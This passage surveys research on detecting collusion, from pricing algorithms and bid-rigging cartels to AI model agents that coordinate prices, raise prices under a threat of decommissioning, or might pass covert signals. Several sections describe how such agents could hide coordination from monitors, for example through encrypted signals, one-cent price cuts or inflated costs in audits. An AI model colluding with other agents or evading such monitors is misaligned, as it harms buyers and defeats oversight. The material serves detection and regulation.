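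Other parts of the pattern do not fit a short-sighted seller. Such a seller would have charged about 1.61 instead of 1.78, because it would have earned more. The algorithms also cut to about 1.54 however small the forced cut was, whereas a short-sighted seller would have stopped at about 1.59 if its competitor had gone down only to 1.74. After small forced cuts, both algorithms went below the forced price before recovering. Calvano and colleagues point out that this makes sense as a punishment but would be strange if prices were just drifting back to a resting point.

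### Collusion or failed learning

Prices can also be high because the algorithms have not learned to undercut each other. Calvano and colleagues discuss a 2008 experiment by Waltman and Kaymak in which Q-learning algorithms chose how much to produce. The algorithms produced less than competitive firms would, which keeps prices up, and Waltman and Kaymak called this collusion. But the effect was larger when the algorithms had no memory and gave no weight to future profits. Algorithms without memory cannot punish a rival for what it did earlier, so they had probably just learned badly. Pricing software can make a similar mistake if it ignores competitors when it estimates demand, because it then underestimates how many customers it would lose by charging more.

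Calvano and colleagues therefore use the word collusion only for high prices that a system of reward and punishment sustains. Their algorithms passed two further checks. First, Δ fell to 16% when the algorithms gave little weight to future profits. Up to 12 of those 16 points could come from rounding, since the sellers could charge only 15 different prices. Second, the algorithms had learned well. In about half of the repetitions, neither could have earned more against the other's strategy, and on average they earned only 0.2% less than they could have.

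The forced price cut shows whether undercutting that particular competitor would have been profitable. In the main experiment it clearly would not have been, so failed learning is a poor explanation of those prices. The test does not show whether real firms' algorithms would ever reach this point. At one typical setting, the algorithms needed 850,000 periods to do so, or about 97 years for a shop that changes its prices every hour. They began raising their prices much sooner, and a firm could train them in a simulation first, but the real market might differ from the simulation.

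After training, such algorithms seem hard for competitors to exploit, contrary to what critics have argued, because even the cleverest opponent could earn hardly any more than the other algorithm already did. Whether competitors could easily exploit them during training remains an open question.

### German petrol stations

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024). Assad, Clark and colleagues studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Nobody publishes which stations use the software, so they inferred it from sudden, lasting shifts in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it reacted to a competitor. If several of these shifts happened at about the same time, they assumed that the station had started to use an algorithm.

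Stations that expect higher profits may be more likely to buy software, which would make the software look more effective than it is. Assad and colleagues dealt with this by using decisions at the brand's headquarters to predict which stations would adopt it, since headquarters does not base its decisions on conditions at one station.

Adoption raised profit margins, but only at stations with competitors nearby. If the software only set prices more skilfully, stations without competitors should have gained too. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted. This fits algorithms that learn to avoid undercutting each other, although two stations with the same software might instead share a built-in rule. Assad and colleagues could not force a station to cut its price and see what happened. The method also depends on correctly inferring which stations adopted the software,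 and a new manager who checks prices more often could cause a similar break in a station's pricing.

An investigator could use breaks like these to find out when somebody replaced the model behind an AI agent. But a developer may update the model, its instructions and its tools on the same day, and the investigator could not tell from the break which change caused it.

### AI models as sellers

AI models can coordinate prices with far less than 850,000 periods of practice. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) put pairs of AI models into the same price game for 300 periods. Each model saw up to 100 periods of past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or the competitor's identity.

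Fish and colleagues first checked whether a model could find the best price without a competitor. GPT-4 did so in all three attempts, and the four other models they tried in 2023 and 2024 never did. The check was sensible because a model that cannot price well alone may charge too much by accident.

Pairs of GPT-4 agents charged more than the competitive price, and small changes in the wording of their instructions made a large difference. Agents told, in effect, not to undermine profitability earned close to the monopoly profit. Agents whose instructions mentioned that lower prices usually increase sales volume still charged 1.69 on average, well above the competitive price of 1.47.

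The agents' notes contain a possible reason. Fish and colleagues found that only 239 of some 88,000 sentences mentioned price wars, but most of those expressed a wish to avoid one. To test whether such notes affected prices, they rewound the game, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let the agent choose again. Its price rose by 0.039 on average, while a note about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. The notes therefore influenced prices, but only slightly, by about 5% of the monopoly markup.

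Fish and colleagues also argue that the agents punished low prices and rewarded high ones. This is less convincing, because the agents' responses were small and competitive sellers also lower their prices when a competitor does. If the competitor's price was 0.10 lower, an agent with the profitability prompt charged about 0.01 less in the next period, and one with the undercutting prompt charged about 0.002 less.

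Some of the other results look more like poor optimisation. Several pairs charged more than a monopolist would, which is bad for both sellers. When an agent with the undercutting prompt faced one with the profitability prompt, it charged less and earned more, so its rival's response did not cancel the gain from undercutting. Telling agents to prefer early profits to later ones made almost no difference (1.685 compared with 1.689), although impatience largely eliminated collusion among Calvano's algorithms. GPT-4 therefore seems to set high prices partly to avoid starting price wars and partly because it misses the profit available from undercutting.

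High prices persisted as the models improved. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the profitability prompt. The average price was 1.79, and the average profit gives a Δ of 43%. This Δ is about half of what Calvano's algorithms achieved, but after 300 periods instead of hundreds of thousands.

AI models can also divide a market. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which firms run by AI models chose how much of several products to make. With a persistent memory, the firms came to specialise in different products without messaging each other. The companies in the spectrum auction used threats and codes to reach a similar division.

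Messages may still help agents coordinate. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market with five buyers and five sellers, all run by AI models. Each unit was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer, so the competitive price was $90. In some sessions the sellers could message each other every round. In those sessions they asked for higher and increasingly similar prices, and another AI model that read their reasoning found more signs of coordination.

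This did the sellers little good. The average trade price was $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. Total profit was lower with messages, at $451 compared with $613, although that difference is also uncertain. The sellers probably missed some trades by asking for more. A monitor that judged collusion by what sellers wrote would have flagged groups that were not especially successful at colluding.

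Pressure had a much clearer effect. Agrawal and colleagues gave some sellers a message from the chief executive saying that management was tracking their average trade price and would decommission them if they did not keep healthy margins. The average price rose to $96.26. This was at least partly obedience, since the sellers had been told they would be judged on their prices. A warning that a regulator was reading their messages lowered the average price to $86.24 without the pressure, but with both the warning and the pressure it was $96.16.

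Agrawal and colleagues also describe how sellers could signal without messages by lowering an asking price by one cent when the market is stuck. The cut is worth almost nothing to a buyer, so a competitor is left wondering what other purpose it serves, as with the 378 at the end of a bid.

### Forcing a price cut on an AI agent

The forced price cut should work on AI agents too, if the investigator controls the market or can copy it. The investigator needs a saved state of every agent, including its notes and whatever it has read, and must be able to change one price and let the game continue. It also helps to know the costs and the demand, to calculate how a short-sighted seller would respond.

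Calvano's test assumes that a trained algorithm follows a fixed strategy, but an AI model may choose a different price each time it faces the same situation, so the investigator must run the game many times with the forced price cut and many times without it. If an agent's price has a standard deviation of 0.10 between runs and the cut makes it charge 0.04 less on average, the investigator needs about 100 runs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

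The agent that was forced to cut its price will find a price in its records that contradicts its plan, and may react to that contradiction instead of to its competitor. It might also conclude that somebody is testing it. The investigator can avoid some of this by replacing that agent with a simple program after the cut and studying only the other agent, but then cannot see whether the original pair would have returned to high prices.

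Outside markets, a price cut often has no obvious equivalent. If two agents review each other's work and never report a fault, an investigator could make one of them report a real fault and see whether the other becomes stricter in return. There is no formula for how strict an honest reviewer would be, so the investigator would need to compare the pair with other reviewers.

Even clear punishment does not prove that agents used a covert signal, because two agents that had learned from public prices to punish undercutting would respond the same way as two that had secretly agreed to. To test for a code, an investigator could replay the market with the $313,378 bid changed to $313,400 and see whether the other bidder still backs down. If the market cannot be replayed, the investigator has to rely on the record, using statistical screens and checking whether each seller passed up profitable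 prices.

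## Screening bids and prices for collusion

An authority that has no messages to read and cannot replay the market can still check whether the bids look like those of competitors. A screen is a statistic computed from bids or prices that flags patterns unlikely under competition. An authority can use it to decide where to investigate, but not to establish whether or how the firms agreed on anything. Early results were poor. In the 1970s the US Department of Justice set up a unit to investigate auctions in which firms had submitted identical bids. *A Variance Screen for Collusion* (Abrantes-Metz, Froeb and colleagues, 2005) reports that the unit did not uncover a single conspiracy in six years.

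### Bids that vary too little

Prices set by a cartel often vary less than competitive ones. The usual measure is the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Bids of 100, 101 and 102 have a mean of 101 and a standard deviation of 1, so their CV is about 1%. Bids of 90, 100 and 115 have almost the same mean but a standard deviation of 12.6, so their CV is about 12%. Dividing by the mean makes small contracts comparable with large ones.

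Investigators can calculate the coefficient of variation (CV) for the bids in one tender or for one price over time. Abrantes-Metz and colleagues calculated it for the price of frozen perch that a US military purchasing centre bought from a group of bid riggers. When the conspiracy collapsed after reports of an investigation, the average price fell by 16% and its CV rose from 2.2% to 9.5%. During the conspiracy, the cost of fresh perch had a CV of 16%, far higher than that of the price, so the sellers were hardly passing changes in cost on to the buyer.

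There are two main theories of why cartels would keep prices stable. Members may lie about their costs to get a better deal from the cartel, and a rigid price gives them less reason to lie. A cartel may also worry that fluctuating prices will make buyers suspicious. Neither theory guarantees that screening for stable prices will work. In a study of two other cartels, prices varied less during collusion for lysine but not for citric acid.

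Abrantes-Metz and colleagues then looked for groups of neighbouring petrol stations in Louisville, Kentucky, whose prices were high and moved little. They found none among 279 stations between 1996 and 2002. The highest CV was only about one and a half times the lowest, whereas the perch price's CV had more than quadrupled. The stations may have been competing, or the screen may have missed a cartel. Abrantes-Metz and colleagues were unsure whether screening was a good use of an authority's resources.

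Low variation in prices or bids can easily have an innocent cause. An oil company that sets prices centrally for its own stations will probably change them less often than independent owners do. Builders who get quotes from the same subcontractor will have similar costs, and if the buyer publishes its own cost estimate, every bidder can start from the same number.

### Independent bids and interchangeable firms

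An investigator who knows the firms' costs can rule out some of these explanations. In *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion*, Bajari and Ye (2003) studied contracts in Minnesota and the Dakotas for seal coating, which means spreading oil and gravel on a road to make it last longer. They predicted each bid, as a share of an engineer's cost estimate, from the firm's distance to the site, how much of its capacity was in use, its experience in the state, and its competitors' distance and free capacity.

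Their first test looks at what the prediction leaves over. If two firms bid independently, one firm's unexplained remainder should tell us nothing about the other's. If one firm bids high whenever it is the other's turn to win, the remainders will be negatively correlated. For a correlation r over n joint tenders, Bajari and Ye calculated

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)] × √(n − 3).

The z-score for an honest pair of firms should fall outside ±1.96 only 5% of the time. Firms 2 and 4 bid against each other 67 times with a correlation of −0.525, which gives a z-score of about −4.7.

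The second test is whether firms are interchangeable. If two honest firms swapped locations and workloads, they should also swap bids, so an extra 50 miles to the site should raise both firms' bids by the same amount. Firms in a cartel may respond differently, because they compete less hard against each other than against outsiders. Bajari and Ye tested whether the same coefficients fitted both firms.

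Of 23 pairs, four failed the independence test and one, firms 2 and 5, failed the second test. If all 23 pairs were honest, we would expect about one to fail each test by chance. A result as extreme as the one for firms 2 and 5 (p = 0.004) would occur among 23 honest pairs about 9% of the time, so it is weak evidence. The independence test result for firms 2 and 4 is much too strong to be due to chance. The other three pairs that failed that test rarely met.

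The owners of firms 2 and 5 had also been punished for rigging bids in the 1980s. But Bajari and Ye asked two experienced contractors what profit margins were realistic, and collusion by either pair would have implied margins far above their estimates. On this basis, competition was almost certainly the better explanation. That conclusion depends heavily on the contractors, who ran leading firms in the same industry and might have preferred a finding of competition.

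An incomplete list of costs produces false alarms. Bajari and Ye's first version left out experience in the state, and many pairs of firms failed. When they described the pattern to contractors, they were told that knowing a state's regulations helps. Both tests can also miss a cartel if every member works out a competitive bid and multiplies it by 1.1.

*Econometric Tests to Detect Bid-rigging Cartels* (Imhof, 2017) applied both tests to a cartel that had rigged every road contract in the Swiss canton of Ticino from 1999 to 2005. All the local road builders belonged to the cartel and had to attend weekly meetings. *Screening for bid rigging in road construction* (Karagök and Müller, 2024) estimates that it raised prices by 35% on average. Yet 89% of the pairs of firms passed the independence test and 68% passed the other. One likely reason is that the cartel gave contracts to nearby firms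 with free capacity, roughly as competition would have done.

The independence test did much better on tenders that one firm in the pair had won while the other submitted a deliberately high bid, with 69% of pairs failing. Some of this improvement may come from how the tenders were selected. If one of the two bids has to be the lowest, a high bid from one firm means the other bid low, even when the firms bid independently.

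### Near ties

Cartels often take turns to win, or leave each contract with the incumbent, the firm that already has it. Honest firms can produce both patterns, because a busy firm has higher costs and an incumbent knows the job. *Using Bid Rotation and Incumbency to Detect Collusion* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes collusion from honest competition by comparing firms that narrowly won with firms that narrowly lost, which doesn't require knowing most of the costs.

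Suppose a firm has a 41% chance of winning if it bids $99,000, 40% if it bids $100,000 and 39% if it bids $101,000. It bids $100,000. There is a 2% chance that the lowest competing bid is within $1,000 of this, and a 1% chance that it is within $1,000 and higher. The firm therefore wins half of its near ties. In general, if D(b) is the chance of winning with a bid of b, the chance of winning a near tie is

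[D(b) − D(b + ε)] / [D(b − ε) − D(b + ε)],

where ε is the largest gap that counts as near. This approaches one half as ε shrinks, as long as D falls smoothly. A firm with low costs wins more auctions, but it does not win more of its near ties. Under competition, narrow winners and narrow losers should therefore be equally busy and equally likely to be incumbents.

Kawai and colleagues prove that this holds even without assuming a smooth D, on two main conditions. Preparing a bid must cost something, and a tiny change in a competitor's bid must not greatly change what a losing firm expects to earn later. A cartel that punishes undercutting breaks the second condition. Firms would also break it if they had learned to punish each other without exchanging a message, as Calvano and colleagues' pricing algorithms did.

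One test of the method used school milk auctions in Ohio, where dairies near Cincinnati had agreed not to undercut the incumbent. Outside two years when the cartel broke down, incumbents won 86% of the auctions in which only cartel members bid. They also won 81% of the auctions without any cartel members, so their win rate alone would hardly have revealed the cartel. In near ties, the winner was 38 percentage points more likely than the loser to be the incumbent when only cartel members bid, but only 7 points more likely when none did.

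This is encouraging, but the cartel estimate comes from only 266 bids, and its 95% range is about 2 to 73 points. We calculate that even the difference between the two groups could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.10).

Kawai and colleagues studied about 11,000 auctions for municipal construction in north-eastern Japan between 2004 and 2018. No firm had been charged with rigging them. Narrow winners were 18 percentage points more likely than narrow losers to be incumbents, and had won less work in the previous 90 days. The difference in recent work appeared only among high bids, where we would expect a cartel. The incumbents' advantage fits collusion less well, because it was at least as large among low bids (32 points, against 26 among high bids). As a check, they also compared firms that narrowly came second with firms that narrowly came third, because a cartel has little reason to care who comes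 third. They found no significant differences.

A cartel that knew about this test could tell the losers to bid well above the winner, leaving no near ties to examine. But the winning bid would then stand apart from the rest, which is itself suspicious. *On suspicious tracks* (2023) notes that researchers have found isolated winning bids in cartels' tenders in Japan, Canada and Switzerland.

### From 282 tenders to eight fined firms

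The Swiss competition commission, COMCO, began developing screens in 2008. It wanted simple screens that used public records, because asking firms for data would have warned them and let them destroy evidence. *Screening for Bid-rigging* (Imhof, Karagök and Rutz, 2017) describes how COMCO examined 282 road-building tenders, with 1,491 bids from 138 firms, in a canton where nobody had reported a cartel.

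The CV alone showed no suspicious period, so they added a screen for cover bids, which are bids that a firm makes in order to lose. Witnesses in earlier cases had said that the chosen winner usually bid 3 to 5% below the next firm. The losers, meanwhile, tended to stay close together, since none of them wanted to look overpriced. The relative distance measures this pattern:

RD = (second-lowest bid − lowest bid) / standard deviation of the losing bids.

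For bids of 100, 105, 106 and 107, the gap between the two lowest bids is 5 and the losing bids have a standard deviation of 1, so the relative distance (RD) is 5. The coefficient of variation (CV) of all four bids is about 3%.

Imhof and colleagues treated a relative distance (RD) above 1 as suspicious, but this is a weak test when there are few bidders. If three firms pick their bids independently and at random from the same range, the RD exceeds 1 about 59% of the time. Imhof and colleagues therefore also required a low coefficient of variation (CV), and based the CV threshold on cartels that the Swiss Competition Commission (COMCO) had already caught. Tenders in Ticino had an average CV of 3% during the cartel and 9.8% after it, while those rigged by a looser cartel in Aargau averaged 6%.

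They flagged 80 tenders with thresholds of 6% for the CV and 1 for the RD, and 38 with thresholds of 3% and 1.3. Whichever thresholds they chose, the same 17 firms had each bid for at least a tenth of the flagged tenders. They then counted how often these firms had bid against each other, which pointed to a group of six. In one region, the six had won 19 of the 21 flagged tenders. Pairs within the group had also beaten each other about equally often, as we would expect if they were repaying favours.

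COMCO opened an investigation in 2013, found proof of collusion when it searched the firms' premises, and fined eight firms in 2016. This is the best evidence that screening can work, because the case began with bids alone. But the method took a lot of judgement. Imhof and colleagues had no automatic rule for grouping the firms, and their thresholds came from the same industry in the same country. They also found a second group with weaker signs of collusion, and we can't tell from one successful case how many innocent groups the method would flag elsewhere.

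### Classifiers that cross a border

Researchers can train a classifier on tenders already known to be rigged or honest instead of choosing thresholds by hand. *Machine Learning with Screens for Detecting Bid-Rigging Cartels* (Huber and Imhof, 2018) did this with Swiss construction tenders. *A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels* (2020) reports that several such models classified 81 to 83% of tenders correctly in two Swiss cases where all the bidders belonged to the cartel. Fixed thresholds for two screens did worse. *Detecting bid-rigging coalitions in different countries and auction formats* (2021) calculated screens for groups of firms instead of single tenders, which improved on these results by three to seven percentage points.

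Huber, Imhof and Ishii (2022), in *Transnational machine learning with screens for flagging bid-rigging cartels*, applied the method to Okinawa, Japan. Models trained and tested on the Okinawa cartel classified 88 to 97% of cases correctly. As in Switzerland, rigged bids varied less and were more lopsided than competitive ones. A model trained on data from both countries was correct in 82 to 88% of cases, according to the University of Fribourg's summary of an early version of the study, *Working Paper 519 is out now* (2020).

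A model trained on bids from Switzerland or Japan was less accurate when used in the other country. This is probably because honest bids are closer together in some markets than in others, so a coefficient of variation that suggests a cartel in Switzerland may be normal in Japan. A model can learn this difference only if it is trained on data from both countries.

More recent results show a similar loss of accuracy. *Public procurement cartels* (2026) combined many screens and classified 97% of cases correctly when the training and test data came from a single cartel, but only 70 to 84% across different countries and types of cartel. The lower figures are the better guide for an authority looking for an unknown cartel. *Catching Bid-rigging Cartels with Graph Attention Neural Networks* (2025) addresses the transfer problem. It applies a type of neural network designed for networks of connected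 items to data from 13 markets in seven countries.

### Auditing a seller's regret

Another approach is to check whether a seller passed up more profitable prices. In Calvano and colleagues' price game, a seller that matches its competitor's monopoly price of 1.92 passes up the extra 0.07 per period it could earn by undercutting. This 0.07 is the seller's regret, the extra profit it could have made by following another rule. If both sellers charge the competitive price, neither has any regret.

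The simplest version of regret compares the seller's profit with what it would have earned by charging one fixed price throughout. Suppose a seller charges $10 on half of the days and earns $5 a day, and charges $6 on the rest and earns $3 a day, for an average of $4. Charging $9 every day would have earned $6 a day on the $10 days but only $1 a day on the $6 days, for an average of $3.50. If no other fixed price does better than $4, the seller has no regret by this measure, even though it charged too much on the $10 days.

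Calibrated regret detects pricing mistakes that a comparison with a single fixed price can miss, because it allows a different replacement for each price the seller charged, such as "whenever you charged $10, charge $9 instead". *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) proposes that regulators audit pricing algorithms by checking whether this regret is low. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) shows that the weaker fixed-price test is not enough, because an opponent can manipulate some algorithms that pass only that test into charging more than the competitive price.

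A regulator cannot see what a seller would have earned at prices it never charged, so the audit requires the algorithm to try other prices occasionally and keep a record. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* defines the data requirement as the shortest record that makes it rare to fail a seller whose true regret is at or below a target, or to pass one whose regret is at least twice the target even under the assumptions about its costs that the data allow.

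The length of this record depends on the target, how noisy profits are, and how often the seller experiments. Suppose the target is 0.01 and profit at some alternative price has a standard deviation of 0.1. Distinguishing a regret of 0.01 from one of 0.02, with a 5% chance of each error, takes about 1,100 observations at that price. If the seller tries the price in one period out of 20, that takes about 22,000 periods, or two and a half years for a shop that sets its prices every hour. Halving the target would quadruple the time.

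Hartline and colleagues refine the test by calculating the highest regret compatible with the data, so a seller cannot pass merely because its record has too little data to show what it missed. But a seller can still pass wrongly by pretending to have higher costs. In Calvano's game, a price of 1.92 would be the best response to a competitor's 1.92 if each unit cost about 1.53 to make. A seller whose real cost was 1 would have no apparent regret if it behaved as if its cost were 1.53.

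An innocent seller can also fail the audit, because an algorithm has high regret if it is bad at pricing or charges too little. Hartline and colleagues see the audit as suggesting a per se rule, under which certain conduct is illegal whatever the intention behind it. This would make sense as regulation, because regulators could tell firms to use better algorithms. The audit is less convincing as a detector of collusion, especially for AI models such as GPT-4, which seem to miss profitable price cuts even without coordinating with a competitor.

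### AI agents that bid for work

AI agents may bid for contracts on a public platform, for tasks inside a company, or for time on the company's processors. The market's operator sees every bid, including the losing ones. To use these tests, the operator should also record what each agent could see when it bid, which model and instructions it used, which jobs it had already won, and how much processor time each job took.

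Thresholds from road building would be useless here, because three copies of a model that read the same task description might bid 100, 101 and 102 without any contact. The operator can find the right baseline by asking copies to bid for the same tasks in isolation. If the isolated bids also have a coefficient of variation (CV) of 1%, then a CV of 1% in the market is almost no evidence of collusion.

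Both of Bajari and Ye's tests are also less reliable when bidders share a model. Copies tend to misjudge the same tasks, so the unexplained parts of their bids will rise and fall together even if they bid independently, which could look like collusion. Colluding copies would probably pass the interchangeability test, because they are interchangeable by design. A shared mistake should produce a positive correlation and taking turns a negative one, so a strong negative correlation between two copies would be much harder to explain without collusion.

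The near-tie design is more promising, because two copies with the same habits should still each win about half of their near ties. It could fail if the agents use different models. For example, if one model tends to choose prices that end in 99 and another rounds up to the next hundred, the first will win near ties between them without any agreement. The proof also assumes that bidding is costly and that bidders learn from past results, but bidding may cost an AI agent almost nothing, and the agent may start each task with no memory of earlier ones.

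An operator could run a regret audit faster than a competition authority could. It can rerun a saved auction with a different bid instead of waiting for the agent to experiment, and it can measure a job's processor time, which makes it harder for the agent to misstate its costs. An agent could still waste processor time on purpose to make its costs look high. The operator must also know what the agent was trying to do, because an agent told to win as many tasks as possible will bid too low and have high regret without colluding.

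All of these tests depend on the bids, so two agents that bid honestly but secretly share the answers to their tasks would pass them. The operator also needs to check whether the agents' other logged actions depend on each other.

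## Testing logs for dependence between agents

An investigator can test prices, file names or pauses for a signal by measuring how much knowing one agent's actions helps predict another's. The investigator doesn't need to know what the actions mean. But agents can also act alike for innocent reasons, which raises the measurement too, so most of the work is choosing a baseline to compare it with.

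### Mutual information

Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one quantity tells us about another. For the actions X and Y of two agents, it is

I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y),

where H(X, Y) is the entropy of the two actions taken together. If the agents act independently, the entropies add up and the mutual information is zero.

In the earlier example, two agents made the same choice between raising and holding a price 75% of the time. If each raises half the time, each has 1 bit of entropy. Both raise with probability 0.375, both hold with probability 0.375, and each kind of mismatch has probability 0.125, so their joint entropy is 1.81 bits. The agents therefore share 1 + 1 − 1.81 = 0.19 bits of information. They would share the same amount if they disagreed 75% of the time. Detecting both patterns is useful in a search for signals, because a convention can link any action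 to any other, such as a low bid to a long file name.

Conditional mutual information measures what the agents still share once we know a third quantity Z:

I(X; Y | Z) = H(X | Z) + H(Y | Z) − H(X, Y | Z).

If Z is a public cue that each agent independently follows 85.4% of the time, each agent has 0.60 bits of entropy given the cue and the pair has 1.20. The pair's entropy equals the sum of the individual entropies, so the cue accounts for all 0.19 bits of mutual information between the agents.

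An investigator should condition only on events that happened before the agents acted. Suppose two agents each flip a coin, and the platform records a conflict whenever the results differ. Anyone who knows about the conflict and one agent's result can work out the other's, so the agents seem to share one bit of information even though their flips are independent.

Encryption can hide a real link between two agents. Suppose the sender reverses its signal whenever the next bit of a secret random key is 1, and the recipient uses the key to recover the message and acts on it. The two agents' actions share no information unless the key is known, in which case they share one bit per round.

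### Transfer entropy

Mutual information is the same in both directions, so it can't show which agent influenced the other. Transfer entropy uses the order of events. It measures how much agent X's last action helps to predict agent Y's next one, beyond what Y's own last action already reveals:

T(X → Y) = H(Yₜ | Yₜ₋₁) − H(Yₜ | Yₜ₋₁, Xₜ₋₁).

In the earlier example, the second agent copies the first one's last public move, and the first repeats its own move three times in four. To someone who knows only the second agent's last move, its next move has 0.81 bits of uncertainty, but someone who also knows the first agent's last move can predict it exactly. The transfer entropy from the first agent to the second is therefore 0.81 bits, and in the other direction it is zero.

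If both agents follow a new public cue in every round, the transfer entropy is zero in both directions. But if the second agent reads each cue one round late, the first agent's move appears to predict the second's, with a transfer entropy of 0.19 bits, although neither responds to the other. Also conditioning on the earlier cue removes the effect. Transfer entropy can also miss real communication. If the first agent secretly announces its next move before both act, their moves are linked within the same round, so mutual information would detect the link but transfer entropy would not.

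The formula uses only the previous step, but an AI model can react to something it read fifty steps ago. Including more steps soon becomes impractical. Two agents with two possible moves each can produce about a million different histories in ten steps, and a log is unlikely to contain enough examples of each.

### Permutation tests

In a log of limited length, independent agents nearly always appear to share some information. Over 1,000 rounds, two agents that each pick one of 20 prices at random appear to share about 0.3 bits, more than the agents that agreed 75% of the time did. A test that flags any value above zero would therefore produce constant false alarms.

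A permutation test estimates this bias from the log itself. The investigator shuffles the log in a way that should make no difference if the agents are independent, calculates the statistic again, and repeats this many times. If b of m shuffles give a value at least as high as the real one, then

p = (b + 1) / (m + 1).

The added ones are there because the real log counts as one of the possible arrangements.

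The explanations this test can rule out depend on how the investigator shuffles the moves. If two agents made the same move in 75 of 100 rounds, shuffling one agent's moves freely across all rounds would give about 50 agreements, so the observed 75 would look like evidence of signalling. Shuffling the moves only among rounds with the same public cue would give about 75, so the cue would be enough to explain the agreement.

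Free shuffling also destroys the habits in an agent's sequence of moves. Suppose two independent agents each repeat their last move 95% of the time. They will sometimes stay on the same move for long stretches by chance, so the number of agreements in 100 rounds has a standard deviation of about 15, compared with 5 if each move were independent of the last. Seventy-five agreements would be unremarkable, yet a free shuffle would put that count five standard deviations above the average. Sliding one agent's whole sequence forwards or backwards in time is better, because it keeps the agent's habits and breaks only its alignment with the other agent.

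Detecting weak signalling takes a long log, even with a good shuffle. Suppose the two agents that follow a cue agree in 75% of rounds. If the first also signals its choice in one round out of ten and the second copies it, agreement rises to 77.5%. An investigator who knows the cue would need about 780 rounds for an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level.

### Rock paper scissors, poker and a guessing game

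Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava (2022) used the mutual information between players' actions to look for collusion in *Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games*. Their method detected varying levels of collusion in repeated games of rock paper scissors, and they extended it to poker. Rock paper scissors suits the method unusually well because good players try to be unpredictable, so the actions of honest players should share almost no information. In poker, honest players react to one another's bets, so it is much less obvious how much shared information to expect without collusion.

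In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) studied AI agents that could not send each other messages. Ten agents each proposed a whole number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents did not know how many others there were or what the others had guessed. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If every agent responds to "too high" by lowering its number by 5, the total drops by 50 and may overshoot, so the group does better if its members react differently from one another.

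Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. The first prompt contained only the rules. The second also gave each agent an invented character with a name, a job and a personality, and the third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

The main test looked for synergy, which is information that several agents provide together but none provides alone, as with the encrypted signal and its key. If V is the group's error and Xₖ is agent k's guess, the score is

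S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁).

The measure is positive if the group's current error predicts its next error better than the agents' separate guesses do in total. The games were short, so Riedl sorted the numbers into two bins, high and low, to limit bias. Riedl also shuffled the data in two ways. One shuffle mixed up which agent had made which guess, to break any stable roles. The other shifted each agent's guesses in time, which preserved the agent's own pattern but broke its alignment with the rest.

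Only about 3.5% of the groups had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. But when Riedl combined the p-values of all the groups, the result was highly significant (p < 10⁻¹⁶). This can happen if most groups have slightly low p-values that mean little separately, or if the shuffled baseline is slightly wrong in the same way for every group. Riedl's results held up with other baselines and corrections for bias, which makes a faulty baseline less likely. Either way, the test would be of little use to somebody who has the log of only one suspicious group.

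In groups prompted to think about the other agents, the guesses of three agents together helped to predict the group's next error. In the other groups they did not, after corrections for bias and for trends over time. The prompts made no significant difference to how often groups found the target.

The agents had no communication channel, so any dependence Riedl found came from the feedback they all received and from what they had in common. Anyone using this test to detect covert signals would have found real dependence but wrongly attributed it to signalling.

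### Copies of one model

Agents often share the same model. This is the hardest common cause to deal with, because it affects every action but isn't recorded in any log.

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 AI models and 301 people to name any city, colour, number and so on. On average, two separate copies of the same model gave the same answer 58% of the time, compared with 36% for two different models and 14% for two people. When copies were rewarded for giving the same answer, they agreed 72% of the time without communicating. Asked for any positive number, the models chose 1 in 5.8% of cases, compared with 78.8% when they had to match. An investigator who measured the baseline without the reward could easily mistake the rise from 58% to 72% for covert signalling.

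The cue that copies share can look like random noise. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, placed copies of a model in groups of four and had each copy decide whether to participate. A group did best if a third of its members participated. When all four prompts contained the same random identifier, 91% of groups run on GPT-6 Sol and 88% of groups run on Gemini 3.8 Flash were unanimous. If the copies had chosen independently at the same participation rates, 19% and 22% of groups would have been unanimous.

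The models behaved as if they read the identifier as a number and participated if it fell in the lowest third of the possible range. Giving each agent its own random identifier brought the groups' results close to those of independent agents. But some systems create identifiers that begin with the time. Four such identifiers created in the same millisecond were all different but all counted as low numbers, and agents participated in at least 93% of cases. Telling agents to choose at random and independently of the other agents helped only partly. With a shared identifier, 61% of the GPT-6 Sol groups and 69% of the Gemini groups were still unanimous, compared with an expected 18% and 40%.

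Using different models gives only limited protection. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that among 15 models, those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

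Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used classifiers that read a model's internal activity to judge whether a claim was true. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family of models and 0.26 across families, while the share of false claims that both accepted barely changed, at 9.8% and 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share was slightly higher across families. The share depends at least as much on how often each model is wrong as on how closely their errors are linked. Since errors were correlated even across families, an investigator can't assume that agents from different companies have independent errors.

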